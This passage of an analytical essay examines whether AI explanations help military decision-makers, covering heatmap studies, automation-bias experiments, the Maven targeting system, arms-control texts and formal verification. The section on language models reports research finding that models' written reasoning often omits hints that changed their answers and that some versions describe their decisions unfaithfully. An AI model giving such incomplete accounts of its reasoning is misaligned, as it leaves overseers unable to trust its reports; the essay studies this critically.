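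Marques-Silva would prefer to replace such tools with methods that compute sufficient reasons by formal logic. In his example, an informal explanation of a refused loan would fit an approved loan equally well, which can't happen with a sufficient reason. He also argues that modern logic software often solves very large problems that are intractable in theory. But a sufficient reason for a radar image could consist of thousands of pixels, and few people could read it.

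### Cues that nobody suspected

The horse photographs suggest that heatmaps can reveal faults nobody was looking for, but the copyright tag was an unusually easy case because it was visible and clearly had nothing to do with horses. In 2022, Adebayo and different co-authors trained networks to rely on planted cues, and found that explanation tools were poor at revealing a cue the user didn't already suspect. The tools did especially badly with cues that have no particular location, such as a slight blur. A radar set that makes all its images a little noisier would leave such a cue.

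The best-known experiment in which explanations helped users, the wolf and husky experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also had easy conditions. The participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, the researchers selected the ten examples, and the cue was snow, which is easy to see and name.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, raise a more troubling possibility, which is that heatmaps highlight watermarks simply because watermarks stand out. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from as many of dogs, in three versions:

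- In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful cue.
- In another, half of each group had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal.
- In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

The networks trained on the useful watermark relied on it. They scored a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time when the watermark matched the animal as in training, but only 79% of the time when it gave no information.

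Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test pictures and applied five heatmap methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the study of the horses. All five highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, even networks trained on pictures without it. Whether a test picture had the watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned to the watermarked area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%. The methods assigned the watermark much less importance when the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

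This evidence doesn't justify dismissing heatmaps altogether, for two reasons. First, the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against a label, and earlier results for integrated gradients show that this can hide real differences. Second, the watermark affected even the networks trained without it. Their score fell from 90% on clean pictures to 87% when half the pictures had the watermark, so a heatmap that marked it as somewhat important wasn't entirely wrong.

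But an engineer looking for spurious cues needs to know whether the network learned to use the watermark, and these heatmaps gave little indication of whether it had. The finding about the copyright tag remains credible despite this criticism only because the edited pictures confirmed it.

In a radar image, the vehicle often contains the brightest spots. If a heatmap marks pixels as important just because they are bright, it might highlight the vehicle even when the network relies on the ground around it. This is only a conjecture, because Clark and colleagues didn't test radar images, but it is a good reason to mask the vehicle and rerun the classifier before trusting such a heatmap.

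### Reasons written by a language model

Decision-support systems that contain a language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences. These are much easier to read than a heatmap but may be less faithful, since the model generates them in the same way as any other text. Suppose a staff officer asks such a system to assess the disputed track and mentions that the commander expects an attack. The system might answer "probable missile" because of that remark, but give the object's speed and silence as its reasons. The officer could test this by asking again without the remark.

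A language model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave models questions along with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to a system bought today. The rates also cover only hints that the researchers planted, and nobody knows how often models omit other influences. Written steps are probably more reliable when the model needs them to reach its answer, as in a long calculation of an intercept course.

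Researchers can also look inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared versions of a language model that described their own decisions faithfully with versions that did not, measuring which internal components mattered in each version for making the decision and which mattered for reporting on it. The two sets of components were more alike in the faithful versions, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. In the faithful versions, the decision and the report both depended most on layer 38 of the network. In the unfaithful versions, the report also depended most on layer 38, but the decision depended most on layer 49.

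This might one day allow an inspector to check a written reason against the calculation, but it isn't yet a usable test for a single model. Similarity varied so much among the faithful versions that a score one standard deviation below their average would be 0.08, the same as that of a typical unfaithful version. An inspector would also need access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models don't usually give.

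Ordinary attribution tools give weaker results when applied to the internal workings of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP values for 116 internal patterns, then changed those patterns directly to measure their effects. The SHAP values had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of each pattern's effect and no significant correlation with its direction. The reader of a threat assessment needs the direction most, because it shows whether a piece of evidence made the model more or less likely to report a missile.

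### Faithful accounts of bad grounds

Better tools may overcome many of these problems, but even a perfectly faithful, fast and easy-to-read tool would leave a gap. Emmert-Streib and colleagues argue that a learned model is an instrument for analysing data, not a theory of its subject. Even a perfect explanation is therefore limited by the sample of data behind the model. A perfect tool could describe exactly how the network treats an altitude of 4 km, but without known tracks at that altitude, the description would give no evidence that the treatment is right.

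Emmert-Streib and colleagues also distinguish models that predict from models that describe causes. A model can predict well by using anything that usually accompanies a missile, such as a silent transponder. A large attribution to that silence shows only that the model relies on it. Repairing the transponder on a friendly aircraft would lower the aircraft's threat score without changing the crew's intentions, and an enemy who learned to imitate the right reply would lower the score of a real missile too.

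A clear explanation can do harm if people mistake it for a sign of the system's quality. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, warns that explainability may give the impression that a system leaves less room for mistakes. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could have received an accurate explanation of why their system classified the Tornado as a missile without learning that the criteria were too broad for the war in Iraq.

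## Does an explanation help someone who must decide within minutes?

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide, and officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have only a few minutes. Bläsius and Siekmann argue that explanations can do little to help people decide that quickly. Automatic recognition often depends on hundreds of features, and the systems usually can't give simple reasons a person could follow. Even if a system printed the features behind its answer, the staff would not have time to check them. They would usually have to believe the system, although the decision would still formally be theirs.

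If an alarm depends on 300 features and staff have five minutes to decide, checking every feature would leave them one second for each and no time to discuss what to do. But they can also question the alarm by comparing it with something they know from elsewhere. An explanation could be useful without listing every feature if it pointed to one item that is quick to check, such as a speed reading, or showed that only one sensor had reported the attack.

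### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five American intercontinental missiles heading for the Soviet Union. A check showed that the satellite was working properly, and regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning on. He decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), the early-warning system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

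Petrov could doubt the alarm without examining any feature of the satellite's signal. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and had a short test record. American officers had dismissed a false alarm in October 1960 in much the same way, because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time.

A hypothetical example shows how strong such a reason can be. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would report so few. An officer who first thought the alarm was equally likely to be real or false would then put the chance of a real attack at about 2%.

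Bläsius and Siekmann think that a machine might have been more inclined to treat the alarm as real. They also doubt that Petrov acted on evidence alone, since he hoped it was a false alarm and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. They point out that a human decision can depend on who happens to be on duty. Petrov's main argument could also have been wrong, because an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command centres.

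Petrov would presumably have learned from a faithful explanation that the satellite had detected bright spots like those from missile engines. Although true, this might have made the alarm more convincing to an officer who already expected an attack. The explanation could not have identified sunlight as the cause, because a system able to recognise the sunlight would not have raised the alarm. At best, it would have shown that the alarm depended on one kind of signal from one satellite, and Petrov could then have asked what else produces that signal. The system's record of false alarms in testing would probably have helped him more, but that is evidence about reliability and doesn't explain the alarm.

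### An airliner over Tehran

When an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, knowledge of the political situation made the crew's decision worse. Iran had just attacked American positions in Iraq, and the crew expected retaliation. Bläsius and Siekmann write that people in a crisis look for a cause of an alarm among recent events. Once they find a plausible one, they may take the alarm as genuine even if the timing is a coincidence. They suggest that a machine might also have had time to compare the object with civil flight plans.

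However, a machine's advantage over the crew is smaller than it looks. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had not realigned its radar properly after moving it, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. A machine connected to that radar would have received the same false direction and might have failed to match the object to its flight plan, although the size of the radar signal would still have been useful. An explanation that gave the object's direction as the main reason for the alarm might have prompted the crew to check that direction against another radar, if they could contact one in time.

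A machine that takes politics into account could also mislead people. In 2018, the German armed forces started a project called Preview to predict crises and wars from sources such as trade data, social media and intelligence reports. Bläsius and Siekmann know of no link between Preview and nuclear early warning, but they worry that officials assessing an alarm might consult such a system. A prediction of war would then seem to confirm the alarm. An explanation could help by showing that the prediction was based on news and market prices and used no information about missiles.

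### Trust, speed, accuracy and caught errors

Unlike accidents and near misses, experiments can show how often explanations help, but they need to measure several effects separately. An explanation may make people trust a model more. It may also change how fast they decide, how many of the model's errors they catch, and how accurate people and model are together (joint accuracy).

These effects can go in different directions. In an invented example, a model labels 90 of 100 tracks correctly, and the crew uses the opposite label whenever it rejects the model's.

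| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that the crew accepts (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong labels that the crew rejects (of 10) | 5 | 2 |
| Tracks that the crew gets right (of 100) | 77 | 83 |

Explanations raise the joint accuracy of crew and model from 77% to 83%, but the crew catches only two of the model's ten errors instead of five. If the crew accepted every label, it would get 90 tracks right and catch none of the errors. That might be reasonable for sorting photographs, but here one of the ten mislabelled tracks could be an airliner.

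In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from an American law school admission test, with advice from a model about as accurate as people. People and the model together could do better than either alone, but explaining the model's advice did not improve their joint performance further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

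DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 in which teams tested their systems on users. In a retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues, who helped to run the programme, reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help. They also reported that the effort of understanding explanations could make performance worse. Some teams found explanations most useful when the model was wrong, which conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' finding. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. It certainly limits how far either result applies to air defence, where an operator often can't check the model's advice by looking at the object again, as a participant can by rereading a review.

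The users' preference is evidence about trust, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best remedies for misplaced trust make people engage critically with a model's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A crew with one minute to decide can easily get an explanation with one of these faults, because a shorter one leaves more out and a fuller one takes longer to understand.

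### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

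*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

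Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The estimated probability of changing an answer rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a shift from distrust to overconfidence to appropriate reliance. These probabilities measure how much people relied on the AI, but they don't measure how often it misled them, because its recommendation could be correct.

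Harder pictures increased the rate by about 3 percentage points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested increased it by a little under 2. The description took only a second or so to read, but the adviser it described was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

Neither adviser gave a reason for any recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped. Many participants were also poor at the task. The average score in the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, was 2.65 correct answers, only slightly better than guessing. Someone who can't identify the aircraft has little basis for judging the advice, and a trained operator would presumably have more.

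### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and were more cautious about it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the opposite was true of the civilians.

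The cadets were less willing than the civilians to change their answers. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both cases the cadets' rate was around 60% of the civilians'. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was not (4.6%). This description made hardly any difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human had no significant effect on the cadets.

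To measure automation bias more directly, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer. In these rounds, participants could have checked the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of the trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and had better-calibrated trust, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason.

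The cadets' greater skill is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice, and in the earlier survey those who did better during practice changed their answers less often. The cadets' greater response to the word "tested" is also weak evidence of good calibration, because the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in this experiment. Responding to that word might be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where a thoroughly tested system usually is better.

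The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and came from nine countries. The cadets received a little course credit for taking part, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Above all, the cadets are students, and nobody could die from a mistake in the survey. The study gives some reason to think that training can reduce automation bias, but it doesn't show what a tired air-defence crew would do.

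Better models may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is understandable because someone who has seen a system give 500 correct answers has little reason to examine the next one.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The disagreement was less clear-cut in the US Navy's investigation, which found that the system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending. A display that made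 the rising altitude obvious might have helped this crew more than an explanation of how the system classified aircraft.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 2,000 by the following week, as Manson (2026) reported in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. After a month, the total was 13,000, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared the first day's list in advance.

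Much of this work went through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software named after Project Maven. It combines more than 150 data sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps used it before the war to match the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude helps rank targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. An officer who has time can check whether the draft's statements are true. But the draft may not describe how the system ranked the targets, because a language model can give reasons for its answer that leave out some of what influenced it.

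Messmer hopes that faster recognition could give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis. In conventional targeting, commanders may instead use that time to find more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

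Public accounts of how carefully people check the targets that a system recommends are often disputed. Messmer mentions reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected fighters, lacked time to verify its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that how operators used Lavender reflected the level of confidence their commanders had chosen to accept.

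### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The most detailed account of the targeting is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had not published its findings as of 23 October. No published official finding attributes the strike to a model's error.

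According to these officials, the main intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown for years that a wall separated the school from the neighbouring base. One analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Before the war, staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had previously taken hours. The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

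Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials cited by Military Times also blame people, not AI, because people maintained the outdated data.

The officials describe an unusual case of automation bias, in which some staff apparently trusted the software to do a check that its maker says it was not meant to do. They also mention other causes, including the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon's cut from ten people to one in the Central Command team that works to prevent civilian harm. No member of such a team reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

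If this account is right, a faithful explanation of why the site was on the list could have been "the database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard facility", which would have repeated the mistake. The date when someone last confirmed the entry would have been more useful. A reviewer who saw that nobody had confirmed it for, say, ten years could have asked for a recent image without knowing anything about how Maven works. The deadline in this case also came from a decision about when and how heavily to attack. A planner choosing targets for an opening strike may be able to take another day, unlike officers waiting for incoming missiles.

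According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has added a function to Maven since the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The person says it has already found some. This is a more direct way to catch errors than explaining an output, but it could lead staff to assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike, which is the other form of automation bias.

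### The Pentagon's answers

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people will always decide what to shoot at and when, but that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz. His spokesperson, Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI first screens the data so that human analysts can focus on higher-level analysis and verification.

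If that is how the process works, faster screening could improve checking. But most of these answers concern who decides and who is responsible, and a person can make a decision and be responsible for it without having a realistic chance to notice a mistake. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this objection at a congressional hearing in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She said the person who makes the final decision in many cases lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces can't maintain their present form of oversight at such speeds and will have to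 redesign it.

Mysyshyn and Summers offer judgements without measurements. The Pentagon could test its critics' claims and its own by recording how long reviewers spend on each target and how many they reject. It could also put targets with known errors into exercises and count how many of these the reviewers find, with and without explanations. None of the Pentagon's answers above includes such figures.

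## Should models that cannot be explained be barred from these decisions?

The Pentagon's answers about Maven concern who makes a decision. The rules of the Pentagon, NATO and the British Ministry of Defence also cover what that person should understand about the machine. In 2026, governments discussing autonomous weapons nearly agreed on a similar requirement. But none of the military rules described below bars a model simply because nobody can explain it.

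### What official texts ask for

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that AI should be "traceable". The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies these principles to weapons. NATO included "explainability and traceability" among the principles in its 2021 AI strategy. Britain's JSP 936 (2024), a rulebook on dependable AI in defence, implements ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021.

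| Text | What it asks for | Who has to understand | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | Appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with methods and data open to audit | Relevant personnel | The department |
| Directive 3000.09 | Technologies and data sources that staff can audit and explain, and a readily understandable interface | Relevant personnel and trained operators | The department |
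| NATO principle | AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent | Not stated | Member states, politically |
| JSP 936 | Appropriate understanding of systems and their outputs, with the means for it built into the design | Relevant individuals | The British ministry |
| ICRC position | A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Mainly the weapon's users | Nobody, as it is a recommendation |

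None of these texts defines how much understanding is enough. The British principles of 2022 come closest to specifying who decides. They acknowledge that some learned models are hard to explain fully, and allow an audit of the system or its outputs instead, if it satisfies the people who are formally responsible. This rule is workable, but it lets those people set their own standard.

The American texts require staff to understand a system in general, but don't clearly require a reason for each output. An engineer could meet the "traceable" principle with good records of the training data and still be unable to say why the system classified a particular track as a missile. The ICRC's proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, so it largely requires that people be able to predict them.

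The directive may also change soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July and called for tighter definitions. The table lists the requirements of the 2023 version, which covers weapon systems. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, and says this would need a new definition. Software like Maven, which ranks targets but does not fire on them, therefore seems to be largely outside the directive.

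American targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revised doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

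### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injuries or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states, which decide by consensus. Its group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), did not contain the word "explainable". Under the draft, states should make sure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, through realistic tests, guidance and training. States should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias.

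A later draft added that the systems should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An automatic transcript of the final session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the debate. Mexico and Peru supported the addition. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", and Australia said a system needs to be explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It proposed that outputs should be explainable to the people who decide on a system's development and use.

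This answer was more precise than any in the existing texts, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms, along with references to design and development. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text in general, but doesn't say who objected to these terms. The group's chair says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

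The report is not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the convention's members gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately.

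Even a binding treaty on these lines would leave out many of the systems that matter here. The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode would probably count, but a classifier that suggests targets to an analyst wouldn't, nor would a warning system that reports an attack to a president. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't settle what kind of model may produce the warning.

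### Readable models where they work as well

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. That condition makes her proposal narrower than the ban on black boxes it is often described as. She also offers a milder version that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives, which an armed force could easily put into a contract.

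Her best-known example is the court program COMPAS, which may use more than 130 facts about a person. Another program, which searches for short lists of rules, found a list that is about as accurate. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these facts and easily spot a typing error in the number of offences.

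Rudin also argues that such simple models should exist. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that nobody recorded, which limits how accurate any model can be. Many different models come close to that limit, so some of them are probably simple. Readable models can also become more accurate over time, because engineers who understand them notice bad data and fix it.

This argument is convincing for air tracks. The inputs, such as speed or a missing transponder reply, are few and have clear meanings, and an aircraft's behaviour depends on many things the radar can't measure. A supplier who wants to use a neural network for this task should have to show that it beats a well-made tree or rule list on new tracks.

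The argument that simple models can match complex ones is much weaker for images. A clear photograph of a tank usually contains enough information for the right label, so missing information doesn't limit both kinds of model to the same low accuracy. Short rules about individual pixels are unlikely to find a tank that may appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and from any side.

Rudin accepts that images need a different kind of model. With Chen, Li and other colleagues, she developed one in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, then adds up the weighted similarities. A user can see, for example, that the model chose a species because the bird's head resembles one in a training photograph. On photographs of 200 bird species, the model was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it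 was built on, and combining several such models recovered much of the loss.

A person can read the final sum, but the comparisons behind it are still hard to check because a neural network calculates the similarities. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes too small to see could make such a network match a stored bird's head to another bird's belly.

A compromise is to have the network report things that people can verify. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained networks to detect named signs in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs, and then grade the arthritis from those signs alone. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that finding and get a new grade. A radar classifier built this way might report that a vehicle is 7 metres long and has a turret, and an analyst could measure the length. However, someone has to label these properties in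 every training image, and the network may still report a turret based on the ground around the vehicle.

Published accuracy figures don't show how much less accurate a readable model would be on radar images. On the MSTAR benchmark, networks can exploit the background, which would give them an advantage over a model that used only a vehicle's measurements. A fair comparison would use scenes that neither model had seen in training. Shaya's ordinary network did so badly on unseen scenes that a readable model might well match it.

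### Training instead of explanations

Wood thinks the question often doesn't arise in practice, because most autonomous weapons now in use, including anti-radiation missiles, contain little or no AI. Ships' close-range defensive guns, for example, assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Users of such weapons have to know when they will and won't work. Knowing why may help users learn this faster, but they can use the weapons responsibly without knowing why.

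Wood extends the argument to AI that really is opaque by comparing it with animals in combat roles. A dog's handler can't explain how the dog picks out a scent, but after enough training together the handler can predict what the dog will do and respond to it. He thinks this teamwork matters more to soldiers than explanations, which mainly serve the people who design or repair a system. He doesn't oppose explainable AI, despite his warning about false confidence.

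The Patriot accident supports much of this. Engineers could presumably have explained the system's criteria, and the crew would have gained more from practice with false alarms. The accident is harder to reconcile with his assumption that armed forces act in good faith and normally set their systems to miss some real targets to avoid hitting the wrong ones. Patriot's broad missile criteria increased the risk of hitting the wrong targets to avoid missing real ones, and this didn't require bad faith.

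A dog is also easier to get to know than a classifier. Its handler works with it almost every day, while an air-defence crew may spend years without seeing a hostile missile. The dog doesn't change overnight either, whereas a classifier can when it is updated. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that an update which made a model more accurate could make the model and its users perform worse together, because the users had learned when to trust the old version. An armed force that relied on training its operators would have to repeat some of that training after every significant update.

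Users can't learn from experience about conditions they have never met. The crew could not know how the toy speed rule behaves at 4 km unless the engineers told them that all its training tracks were at low altitude. So users depend on the designers' understanding, but the designers can pass it on as a short instruction, such as "do not rely on the label above 2 km". The Geneva drafts similarly called for capabilities and limits to be understood through tests and training.

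### Proving what a network will do

Some engineers want to replace explanations with evidence about how a model behaves. The most rigorous evidence comes from *formal verification*, which proves that the model follows a stated rule for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested.

The invented two-unit network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose it must never label a cruising airliner a threat, where "airliner" means any object flying at 220 to 260 m/s and at an altitude of 10 to 12 km. The first hidden unit subtracts the altitude in kilometres from twice the speed in hundreds of metres per second. For these objects, twice the speed is at most 5.2 and the altitude is at least 10, so the result is negative and the unit outputs zero. The second unit subtracts the speed from the altitude, so it outputs at least 10 − 2.6 = 7.4. The network subtracts this output and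 adds 0.2 to get the score, which is therefore at most −7.2. A score below zero means "no threat", so the rule holds for all these objects.

A second rule might be that every object at or above 300 m/s and at or below 5 km is a threat. The first unit is always positive for these objects, but the second may be zero or positive, so the proof must cover both cases. When the second unit is zero, the score is positive and the rule holds. When it is positive, the score simplifies to 4*a* − 2.5*b* + 0.2, where *a* is the speed in hundreds of m/s and *b* is the altitude in km. This score is lowest for the slowest and highest object the rule covers, at 300 m/s and 5 km, where it is −0.3, so the rule is false. At 300 m/s, the rule fails only above 4.88 km, so tests at 1, 2, 3 and 4 km would not have revealed the problem.

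Each additional hidden unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs avoid checking most of these cases by showing that many units can't change between zero and positive within the range in question.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to report "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units, to imitate the table.

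Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten rules on these networks with a verification program. Four of the results show the range of outcomes:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never gets the best score | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
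| If the two aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in the time allowed |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | False, with an example |

The first proof took about eight hours of computing for all 42 networks. It gave assurance that no number of test flights could have given, and nobody had to know what any hidden unit meant. But each rule covers only a limited range. In the first, "close" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The program also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so even its proofs were not completely certain.

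None of the rules requires the aircraft to avoid a collision, which is the purpose of the system. Each rule covers a single recommendation, and a series of recommendations that all obey the rules can still end in a collision. In 2022, Bak and Tran examined whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight ahead. Even under these favourable conditions, they found encounters in which the early networks led to a collision.

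Verification also does not check whether the inputs are accurate or complete. A proof that a network never classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile when the aircraft sends a valid transponder reply would not have saved the Tornado, because it sent no reply.

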